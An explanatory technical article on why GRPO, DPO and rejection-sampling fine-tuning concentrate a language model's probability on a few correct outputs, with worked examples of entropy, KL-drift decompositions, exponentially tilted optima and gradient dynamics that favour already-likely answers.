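# How GRPO, DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning concentrate probability on a few outputs

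## The three training methods and how concentration is measured

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After a model's initial training, developers usually adjust these probabilities further, often by giving the model a prompt, sampling several outputs, scoring them, and changing the model so that the better ones become more likely. Models trained this way answer correctly more often, but they also tend to put most of their probability on a few outputs, even when many others would have earned the same score.

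Researchers disagree about why these methods concentrate probability on a few outputs. The training objective, the update rule and luck in early sampling are all possible causes. They are hard to tell apart because several common measures of concentration also change when training has removed nothing of value.

Three widely used training methods are group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers all three and describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods.

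### Prompts, policies and checkers

The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output. In mathematics it usually compares the final answer with a stored one, so an accepted output can still contain faulty steps. The correct set is the set of outputs the checker accepts, and the policy's accuracy, ρ, is its total probability on that set. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the policy at the start of training, used to measure how much the policy has changed.

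A small example will carry most of the arithmetic. Take one prompt with four possible outputs. A, B and C are correct, and one can think of them as three different ways of solving the same problem. D is wrong. The reference model gives them these probabilities:

- A: 0.30
- B: 0.15
- C: 0.05
- D: 0.50

Its accuracy is therefore 0.50. An output's share is its probability divided by the accuracy, so the shares of A, B and C are 60%, 30% and 10%.

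The checker gives A, B and C a reward of 1 and D a reward of 0, so the expected reward is ρ. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training signal depends on whether an output is correct, not on how probability is spread among the correct outputs. A policy that always answers A has the same expected reward as one that mixes A, B and C.

### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. The older algorithm trains a second network to predict how well an output will score. GRPO does without that network and compares each output with its neighbours. For every prompt the policy samples a group of outputs, the checker or a reward model scores them, and each output i receives an advantage:

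advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight outputs are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct output gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With four correct out of eight, the values are +1 and −1. If all eight have the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) set this to zero in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, so the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where nearly all or nearly none of the outputs are correct. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for this reason.

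The update raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in an output in proportion to that output's advantage. Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy π is no longer the policy π_old that produced the samples. GRPO therefore multiplies the advantage by the ratio π/π_old for each token, and clips it:

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

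Clipping removes a token's gradient once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε if the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if it is negative. This limits how far a single batch can change a token's probability, but not how far the probability can change over many batches. In the original DeepSeekMath run, the clip had no effect because the developers made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1. Lambert notes that when the clip does take effect, rare but important tokens can drop out of the update. Two newer variants address problems with these per-token ratios. GSPO computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole output, and CISPO clips the weight while keeping a gradient for every token.

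Finally, GRPO can subtract a penalty for reference drift, the distance between the policy and the reference model. The KL strength, β, sets the weight of that penalty. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04 with groups of 64 outputs. Many later systems set β to zero.

### DPO

DPO works on pairs. In the original method, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, the reference model generates two outputs for a prompt, a person marks one as better, and training then runs on the stored pairs without any further sampling. On mathematical tasks a checker can do the marking. Writing π₀ for the reference model, the loss for one pair is

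loss = −ln σ( β × margin ), where margin = ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2 whatever the pair. Each step pushes the chosen output up and the rejected one down with a force proportional to β × σ(−β × margin). The σ factor begins at one half and fades as the margin grows. How soon it fades depends on β: for the factor to fall to 0.1, the margin has to reach 4.4 when β is 0.5, and 22 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore permits a very large departure from the reference model.

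For the pair "A over D" in the example, the loss doesn't include B and C, so their probabilities change only as a by-product. Training on this pair can even lower the probability of A. If A falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while D falls from 0.50 to 0.10, the margin rises to 1.2 and the loss goes down, although A is now a third less likely. This is usually called likelihood displacement.

In iterative DPO, developers use intermediate checkpoints to generate new outputs, label those, and train again.

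### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In RFT, the developer samples outputs, discards those that fail the checker, and trains on the rest as if they were human-written examples, maximising the sum of ln π(y) over the outputs y that passed. Wrong outputs have zero weight in this sum, so a wrong output such as D loses probability only because other outputs gain it.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the one-off version in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They took a model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and drew 100 solutions per question. They removed solutions with wrong answers or calculations and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Then they fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on these solutions and the original data. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% under ordinary fine-tuning to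 41.7%.

Removing duplicates made little difference to accuracy in their tests, but it has a considerable effect on the shares. Without it, one-off RFT in the example trains on A, B and C in proportions near 60/30/10, and a policy that fits this data perfectly gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With it, each answer appears once, and a perfect fit gives each a probability of one third. Both results assume that the sample contains all three answers. With 100 draws it almost certainly does, but with eight, C is missing from the sample, and therefore from the training data, about two times in three.

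Repeated RFT runs the cycle of sampling, filtering and training many times. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called RAFT. In each round, the current policy generates several outputs per prompt, the filter keeps those with the highest reward, and training continues from the current policy. STaR, an older method, restarts from the original pre-trained model in every round. It generates one output per prompt by always choosing the most likely next token, and for difficult problems it puts the answer in the prompt and has the model generate the reasoning. In any repeated scheme, an answer that gained probability in one round supplies more of the training data in the next. This doesn't happen in one-off RFT, because all its samples come from the starting model.

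GRPO and repeated RFT are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write both as the same rule, which samples outputs, gives each a weight, and moves the parameters along the weighted sum of the gradients of ln π(y). With a 0-or-1 reward, and leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, every such rule performs gradient ascent on some increasing function of ρ. This function is close to ln ρ for rejection sampling and close to the arcsine of √ρ for GRPO.

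The two functions weight prompts differently. The slope of ln ρ is 1/ρ, which is 20 at an accuracy of 0.05, 2 at 0.50 and about 1 at 0.95. GRPO's function, scaled to twice the arcsine to match its update, has slopes of 4.6, 2 and 4.6 at the same points, so GRPO still gives substantial weight to prompts that the policy has nearly solved. Neither function depends on the shares. With one prompt and a sufficiently flexible model, each reaches its maximum at any policy with ρ = 1, whether that policy gives only A or all three answers.

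### Higher accuracy and lost variety

Training can make a correct output more likely by moving probability to it from wrong outputs or from other correct ones. Suppose that training changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D in the example to 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. The probabilities of A, B and C have all doubled, so each one's share of the total correct probability is unchanged. Suppose instead that the policy ends with 0.50 on A, 0.50 on the wrong output D, and nothing on B or C. It makes as many errors as before and has lost two of its three solutions. Only the second case is concentration, in the sense of shares becoming more unequal.

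Yuan and colleagues' counts show that a more accurate model can produce less varied solutions. Of 100 solutions per question, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produced 53.3 correct ones on average, with 5.25 distinct equation lists among them. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct ones but only 2.78 distinct lists, even though more correct solutions gave it more chances to vary. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the training questions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, raised the larger model's count to 4.77 distinct lists and lowered its correct solutions to 82.4. Because the comparison is between different models rather than one model before and after RFT, it doesn't show how RFT itself changes the shares.

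Yu, Li and Wu (2026) define correct-solution mode collapse in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They take the outputs that the checker accepts and whose reasoning is valid, and group them by core solution strategy. Each group is a mode. Collapse occurs when training concentrates the distribution over these modes on a substantially smaller effective set, suppressing modes that had non-negligible probability at the start. In complete collapse, a single mode has all the probability in that distribution. A smaller decline in the effective set counts only as contraction, unless it crosses a threshold the experimenter declared beforehand.

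The definition of collapse excludes moving probability from failed outputs to successful ones, which is ordinary learning. It also excludes settling on one wording for a strategy, as long as the other strategies survive, and dropping outputs that reach the right answer by invalid steps. Collapse does not require any mode to vanish, since a language model rarely gives an output a probability of exactly zero.

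### Entropy, effective number and pass@k

Entropy is the most common gauge of spread. For a whole policy it is −Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is zero when one output has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The reference model in the example has an entropy of 1.14. Yu and colleagues show that this figure always splits by checker outcome:

entropy = uncertainty over right or wrong + ρ × entropy within the correct set + (1 − ρ) × entropy within the wrong set

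For the reference model, that is 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0 = 1.14. If the errors disappear and the correct answers keep their 60/30/10 shares, entropy drops to 0.90, about a fifth lower, even though no correct answer has lost probability.

Most training logs record a different measure, the entropy of the next token averaged over the positions in an output. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six GRPO-style objectives and found that ranking the results by this average did not rank them by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove the average close to zero early in training, yet the smaller model still scored 61.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 63.8% for plain GRPO. For all twelve trained models, failed outputs also had higher token entropy than successful ones. If that holds generally, a policy's average entropy will tend to fall merely because it makes fewer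 errors. The study used a single seed and one model family, but the exact split above does not depend on the experiment.

The effective number of modes avoids most of this trouble. It is the exponential of the entropy within the correct set, which converts unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones. Shares of 60/30/10 give 2.45, three equal shares give 3, and a single remaining mode gives 1. Yu and colleagues define retention as the value after training divided by the value before it. They found retention between 83.7% and 99.9% for the smaller model and between 85.9% and 96.2% for the larger. These percentages should be reported with the starting value, because the effective number cannot fall below 1. A prompt that starts at 1.2 retains at least 83% even if it collapses to a single mode, while the 60/30/10 example would fall to 41%.

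The effective number depends on whether outputs are grouped by equation list, strategy or exact text. It also stays the same if A and C swap probabilities, so it doesn't show which outputs are more likely.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For a single prompt it equals 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, where ρ is the accuracy, or pass@1, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes. Pass@k doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the correct outputs, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer has a perfect pass@k for every k.

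Pass@k can detect uneven accuracy across prompts. If two prompts each have an accuracy of 0.50, the average pass@1 is 0.50 and the average pass@8 is above 0.99. If training then raises one prompt to 1.00 and lowers the other to 0.10, the average pass@1 rises to 0.55 while the average pass@8 falls to 0.78. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes this pattern, in which single attempts improve but repeated attempts stay flat or get worse, as the central paradox of training with checkers. At large k, pass@k shows how many problems the model can still solve, but it is at best indirect evidence of how many ways the model can solve each one.

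### How reference drift splits

The standard measure of reference drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a correct output, π(y) is ρ times its share, and π₀(y) is the reference accuracy ρ₀ times its reference share. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore ln(ρ/ρ₀) plus the logarithm of the ratio of shares. Wrong outputs work the same way, with 1 − ρ in place of ρ. Summing over all outputs gives an exact split:

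drift = KL between the accuracies + ρ × KL between the shares within the correct set + (1 − ρ) × KL between the shares within the wrong set

The first term compares two distributions over right and wrong answers, (ρ, 1 − ρ) and (ρ₀, 1 − ρ₀). *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same split for the opposite order, KL(π₀‖π), where the weights are the reference model's ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

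In the example, the third term is always zero because D is the only wrong answer. The drift column below lists the accuracy term, the share term and the total, in that order. The two terms may not add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

| Policy (A / B / C / D) | Accuracy | Pass@4 | Entropy | Effective number of correct answers | Reference drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.05 / 0.50 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 2.45 | 0 |
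| 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.69 + 0 = 0.69 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.69 + 0.24 = 0.93 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20 |
| 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.69 + 0.90 = 1.59 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.00 |
| 0.50 / 0 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 + 0.26 = 0.26 |

Removing all errors raises accuracy from one half to one, which requires a KL divergence from the reference model of at least ln 2, or 0.69. Restricting the reference model to the correct outputs achieves this minimum, because A, B and C keep their 60/30/10 shares. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies the same restricted distribution as the limit of the best KL-penalised policy as the penalty's weight shrinks to zero. Every other error-free policy changes the shares and so has a higher divergence.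 The increase is 0.51 if all the probability goes to A, which has the largest share, and 2.30 if it all goes to C, which has the smallest.

So drift is a poor measure of concentration. Always answering A and always answering C are equally concentrated, yet their drifts are 1.20 and 3.00. An equal split has more drift than a 60/30/10 split, although it is less concentrated. The last row has the smallest drift of any changed policy in the table, even though it has collapsed completely within the correct set, losing B and C, and has corrected no errors.

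Real outputs have hundreds or thousands of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states that the KL divergence of whole outputs is the sum, over all positions, of the expected divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, with the preceding text drawn from the first model. A total divergence of 0.69 over 1,000 tokens averages about 0.0007 per token, which looks negligible in a log, but almost all of it could come from one early token that determines the solution's method.

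KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(π‖π₀) is large when the policy gives high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. KL(π₀‖π) is large when the policy gives very low probability to outputs that the reference model would produce, including errors, and it is infinite for every error-free policy in the table. *The Choice of Divergence* calls KL(π‖π₀) the reverse divergence, while Vojnovic and Yun use "reverse" for KL(π₀‖π), so the name alone is ambiguous. GRPO's penalty uses an estimate that matches KL(π‖π₀) on average when the samples come from the current policy, but Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of that estimate is essentially the gradient of KL(π₀‖π). The value in a training log can therefore be an estimate of KL(π‖π₀) while the updates penalise KL(π₀‖π).

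## The view that the objective itself asks for concentration

One explanation for the loss of variety is that the training objective itself favours concentrated output. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that, under common settings, a policy that solved the training problem perfectly would put most of its probability on one answer or one kind of answer. If so, a better optimiser would only reach the concentrated policy sooner. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that the finding holds whichever optimisation algorithm is used.

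Many researchers had assumed that the objective prevents concentration. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they wrote that the KL penalty maintains diversity and prevents collapse to single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the best KL-penalised policy, which therefore cannot be deterministic. The proof is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, and an output's probability could still be as low as one in 10⁴³.

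### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the reference drift:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Collecting the terms under one sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { ln π(y) − ln[π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] }

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

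and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from π\*, so GX-Chen and colleagues describe KL-penalised training as matching a target distribution. The formula for π\*, known as exponential tilting, is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

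DPO comes from the same formula, solved for the reward: r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers one output to another with probability σ(difference in reward). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z and leaves β times the margin, which is the difference between the two outputs' values of ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)]. This gives the DPO loss. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough policy, DPO therefore has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty.

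Z also cancels when one compares two outputs under the optimum:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp( [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β )

Most of the argument about variety rests on this ratio.

### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's shares

A checker gives A, B and C the same reward, so the exponent in the ratio between any two of them is zero, and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. With β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities in the four-answer example are 0.53, 0.26 and 0.09 for A, B and C, and 0.12 for the wrong answer. Accuracy rises from 50% to 88%, but A, B and C still split the probability of a correct answer 60/30/10. A smaller β reduces errors further without changing that split.

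The same result holds more generally because reference drift splits into an accuracy term and share terms. If the reward part of an objective depends only on ρ, changing the shares adds drift without increasing the reward. This applies to every objective that combines an increasing function of ρ with a penalty on KL(π‖π₀). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves it for pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Training for pass@k changes the effective KL strength, but the optimum is still a tilted reference model with the same shares of correct answers.

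Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. A reference model that splits two correct answers 99 to 1 fails that test. If both answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that split and also fails, but probability has not become more concentrated in the sense used here. With equal rewards, the argument therefore explains why training does not repair a skewed starting model, but not why training would make the skew worse.

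Removing errors can make one strategy more common overall without changing its share of the correct outputs. Suppose a model tries algebra on half its attempts and geometry on the other half, and that algebra succeeds 90% of the time and geometry 10%. Before training, algebra accounts for 90% of the correct outputs. Once training removes the errors, algebra accounts for 90% of all outputs, up from 50%.

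### Small reward gaps become large probability gaps

Graded rewards can concentrate probability on one correct answer. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.0, B and C 0.9, and D zero. With β = 0.05, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of A to B by e², or 7.4, raising it from 2 to about 15. A ends with 92% of the probability, and the effective number of correct answers falls from 2.45 to 1.39. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, the same gap multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³, leaving B with a nonzero but negligible probability.

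Gaps of this size may not reflect an important difference in quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that people choose A over B only 52.5% of the time. At the optimum, the same gap multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 7.4 when β is 0.05, and by 2.7 when β is 0.1.

The answer that gains probability need not be the one that was most likely at the start. If C has the extra 0.1 of reward instead of A, it starts one-sixth as likely as A, and the two become equally likely when exp(0.1/β) = 6, at a β of about 0.056. Above that value, A is still more likely. At β = 0.01, C has over 99.9% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by training a simple distribution over 100 tokens with two high-reward regions, one scoring 0.75 and the other, less likely under the reference model, scoring 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132,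 and the trained distributions switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10. This is good evidence for the theory in cases where the optimiser can reach the optimum. It also gives a way to distinguish between the explanations, because if the objective is the cause, a slightly better answer should overtake a much more likely one once β is small enough.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) extend the argument to strategies, which they define as groups of outputs whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together in a training update. They give each strategy a fixed effective reward and prove that the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the strategy with the highest reward if the gap between that reward and the next highest, divided by β, is large enough.

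The size of this effect depends heavily on treating each strategy's reward as fixed. Suppose algebra and geometry start out equally likely and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If those success rates are the fixed rewards, a β of 0.05 makes algebra 7.4 times as likely as geometry. But a checker scores individual outputs, so the optimum removes the failed attempts within each strategy, and the ratio is only about 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.13. The 7.4 figure applies to a policy that can choose between strategies but cannot get better at carrying them out. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

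### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead

Developers who want variety often consider switching the direction of the KL divergence. Lambert gives the usual reasoning, which is that minimising the forward divergence, KL(target‖policy), encourages the policy to cover every mode of the target, while minimising the reverse divergence, KL(policy‖target), can let it cover only one.

These labels come from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target. If the target has two peaks and the fitted distribution is a single bell curve, minimizing the reverse divergence puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward divergence stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this difference disappears when the fitted distribution has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. Either divergence can then reach zero, where the fit reproduces both peaks. They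 argue that a large language model is closer to this flexible case.

There is also a confusion about which distribution the divergence refers to. The labels concern divergence from the target, but the penalty in training measures divergence from the reference model. Reversing the penalty to KL(π₀‖π) therefore produces a different target. A small increase in π(y) now earns r(y) in reward and saves βπ₀(y)/π(y) in penalty. At the optimum this total must be the same for every output, because otherwise moving probability to the output with the larger total would improve the objective. Calling the common value Λ gives

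π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. The table shows both targets for the four-answer example at β = 0.05.

| Rewards (A / B / C / D) | Penalty | A | B | C | D | Effective number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 / 0 | KL(π‖π₀) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 2.45 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 / 0 | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.585 | 0.293 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 2.45 |
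| 1 / 0.9 / 0.9 / 0 | KL(π‖π₀) | 0.917 | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 1.39 |
| 1 / 0.9 / 0.9 / 0 | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.890 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 1.41 |

Both penalties preserve the 60/30/10 shares when rewards are equal, and both concentrate probability on A to almost the same degree when there is a reward gap. The main effect of the supposedly mass-covering penalty is to leave D, the wrong answer, with about 2.5% of the probability, compared with a few billionths under the other penalty.

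GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with the KL(π₀‖π) penalty does not, in general, minimise a forward divergence from any fixed target. To minimise KL(π\*‖π), a developer would have to sample from π\* and train on the samples with supervised fine-tuning. RFT comes close to this because filtering the reference model's outputs approximates sampling from a high-reward target.

*The Choice of Divergence* argues that the choice of penalty is a key to preserving variety. This is compatible with the view that the objective itself favors concentration if the penalty mainly affects how training proceeds. Experiments with KL penalties could test whether it does.

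### GRPO and the pretrained distribution

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, apply the tilting formula to GRPO and call the method a conservative reweighting of the pretrained model. For a checker's 0-or-1 reward, the optimum's accuracy depends only on β and the starting accuracy ρ₀:

ρ\* = ρ₀a / (1 − ρ₀ + ρ₀a), where a = exp(1/β)

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the pretrained model gives correct answers zero probability, the optimum does too.

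Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot discover solutions whose initial probability is negligible, but the formula alone doesn't support this at the values of β that developers use. At β = 0.04 the multiplier is about 7 × 10¹⁰, enough to raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to 98.6%. The practical obstacle is that such an answer will almost never appear in a group of 64 samples, so no update can reinforce it. This explanation fits their experiments as well as their own does. They trained small transformers from scratch on string-manipulation tasks so that they could control the pretraining data, and found that GRPO helped with unfamiliar variants only when the variants overlapped enough with that data.

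Exponential tilting also only approximates what GRPO does. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's stationary policies, the ones its updates leave unchanged, combine the reward with the reference model differently. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the KL penalty has less effective weight when the policy is more concentrated. But an output's probability still changes by a factor that depends only on its reward, so equally rewarded outputs again keep the ratio they had under the reference model.

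### Without a penalty, the objective leaves the shares open

Many GRPO systems set β to zero. With 0-or-1 rewards, all error-free policies then score equally well, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a degeneracy. Any positive β favours the one among them that keeps the reference shares, but when β is exactly zero, the 60/30/10 policy is one of infinitely many optima.

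Even a positive β may break the tie only weakly. Always answering A has 0.51 more reference drift than the error-free policy with 60/30/10 shares, so its objective value is 0.51β lower. At β = 0.001, the difference is about 0.0005, equivalent to a 0.05 percentage point change in accuracy.

In GX-Chen and colleagues' language-model experiment, training concentrated probability more than the objective's optimum does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. At every β, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers, yet all but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up giving a single answer. In most of these runs it was 1, which the starting model already output more often. The objective cannot explain this extra concentration, so the cause must lie in how training approaches the optimum.

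Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also blame the objective, but their theorem concerns the path of training. They consider a single choice among outcomes, with one adjustable logit per outcome and a softmax that turns the logits into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise. The gradient for outcome i is pᵢaᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. The softmax's normalising term cancels in a ratio, so for any two outcomes

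d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

At the start of the example, A, B and C each have an advantage of 0.5. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and B's at 0.075, so A pulls ahead although the two have the same reward. Its lead then keeps growing because a more likely outcome receives a larger update. In a grid task, the researchers compared two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples reached the outcome with more paths.

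The proof by Sinha and colleagues differentiates expected reward alone, so it does not fully support their claim that such collapse is unavoidable under expected reward, whatever the optimiser or regularisation. A KL penalty would add terms to the derivative. With equal rewards and a penalty on KL(π‖π₀), the optimum has the reference ratio, so any lead that A gained during training would have to shrink again if training ran to the end. Without a penalty, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 − ρ, so the leader's gains slow as errors disappear, and a policy that makes no errors does not change, however its probability is divided.

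The result also depends on the update rule, so the same objective, starting from the same policy, can either widen A's lead or preserve it. The paper's abstract says the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, which would leave A and B at 2 to 1 forever. This is true of natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how far it changes the distribution, but it isn't what the theorem states for ordinary gradient ascent on logits.

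## The view that updates favour answers that are already likely

The policy is trained on its own samples. If one correct answer is already more likely than the others, it is sampled more often and receives more reinforcement, which makes it more likely still. This feedback loop can occur even when all correct answers earn the same reward, so it could explain the extra concentration that the objective does not explain.

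Turner and Einhorn (2023) gave an early version of the argument in a forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which has a reward of 1, or "party", which has a reward of 0.5, and the two start out equally likely. Training compares each reward with a running estimate of the average, which in the example is reset to the latest reward after each sample. Whenever the model samples "party", the estimate drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" is again above the estimate and becomes more likely. Four samples raise the probability of "wedding" from 0.50 to 0.88, and further samples push it towards 1, even though the difference in reward stays fixed.

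A commenter objected that the jumping estimate comes from the choice of learning rate and does not cause collapse. That seems right, because the calculation below uses the exact average and probability still concentrates. Turner later added that he had come to think human-feedback training was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he first believed. The example also doesn't yet explain why probability would concentrate on one of two equally good answers, because "wedding" gets a higher reward than "party".

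### Three methods, one direction

The result by Davis and Recht that GRPO and repeated RFT both climb an increasing function of accuracy has a short proof. Suppose the policy draws M outputs for a prompt, and the weight of each output depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the others are. If S of the others are correct, the weight is b_S for a correct output and a_S for a wrong one. An output contributes its weight times ∇ln π(y) to the update. Since π(y)∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y), the expected contribution for a given S is

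b_S ∇ρ + a_S ∇(1 − ρ) = (b_S − a_S) ∇ρ

The update averaged over S is ∇ρ multiplied by a number that depends only on ρ. That number is the derivative h′(ρ) of some function h, so the expected update is the gradient of h(ρ).

REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that underlies most of the later ones, gives correct outputs a weight of 1 and wrong outputs 0, so h(ρ) is just ρ. For repeated RFT that averages over the correct outputs in each group, the slope is

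h′(ρ) = [1 − (1 − ρ)^M] / ρ

which approaches 1/ρ in large groups, making h the logarithm. For GRPO the slope approaches 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), and h is 2 arcsin √ρ. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, derived the GRPO result independently.

Small groups change the slope a lot on hard prompts. With eight samples and an accuracy of 0.01, the slope for RFT is 7.7 instead of 100, because 92% of groups contain no correct output and produce no update. The direction is still ∇ρ, provided that every correct output in a group gets the same weight. Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, breaks this condition because each copy of a common answer then gets less weight than a rare answer.

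For a single prompt, every choice of h has the same optimal policies. With one logit per answer, the methods share more than that.

### How a lead grows

Give each answer its own logit z, so that its probability is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all answers. Raising the logit of a correct answer a increases ρ at a rate of p_a(1 − ρ). Raising the logit of a wrong answer d lowers it at a rate of ρp_d. Gradient ascent on h(ρ) therefore moves the logits as follows:

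dz_a/dt = h′(ρ)(1 − ρ)p_a for a correct answer

dz_d/dt = −h′(ρ)ρp_d for a wrong answer

The logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers is the difference of their logits, so

d/dt ln(p_a/p_b) = h′(ρ)(1 − ρ)(p_a − p_b)

Sinha and colleagues' formula is the special case where h′(ρ) = 1 and rewards are equal. The likelier answer's lead still grows, but more slowly as errors disappear, and h′(ρ) sets the overall speed.

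The more likely of two wrong answers loses probability relative to the other at a rate of h′(ρ)ρ times the difference in their probabilities. Training therefore makes probability more even among wrong answers and more concentrated among correct ones. A measure of spread over all outputs mixes these two effects.

h′(ρ) scales every logit's movement by the same factor, so changing h changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it follows. For a single prompt, REINFORCE, repeated RFT and GRPO all follow the same path. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, prove the same for the related methods Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

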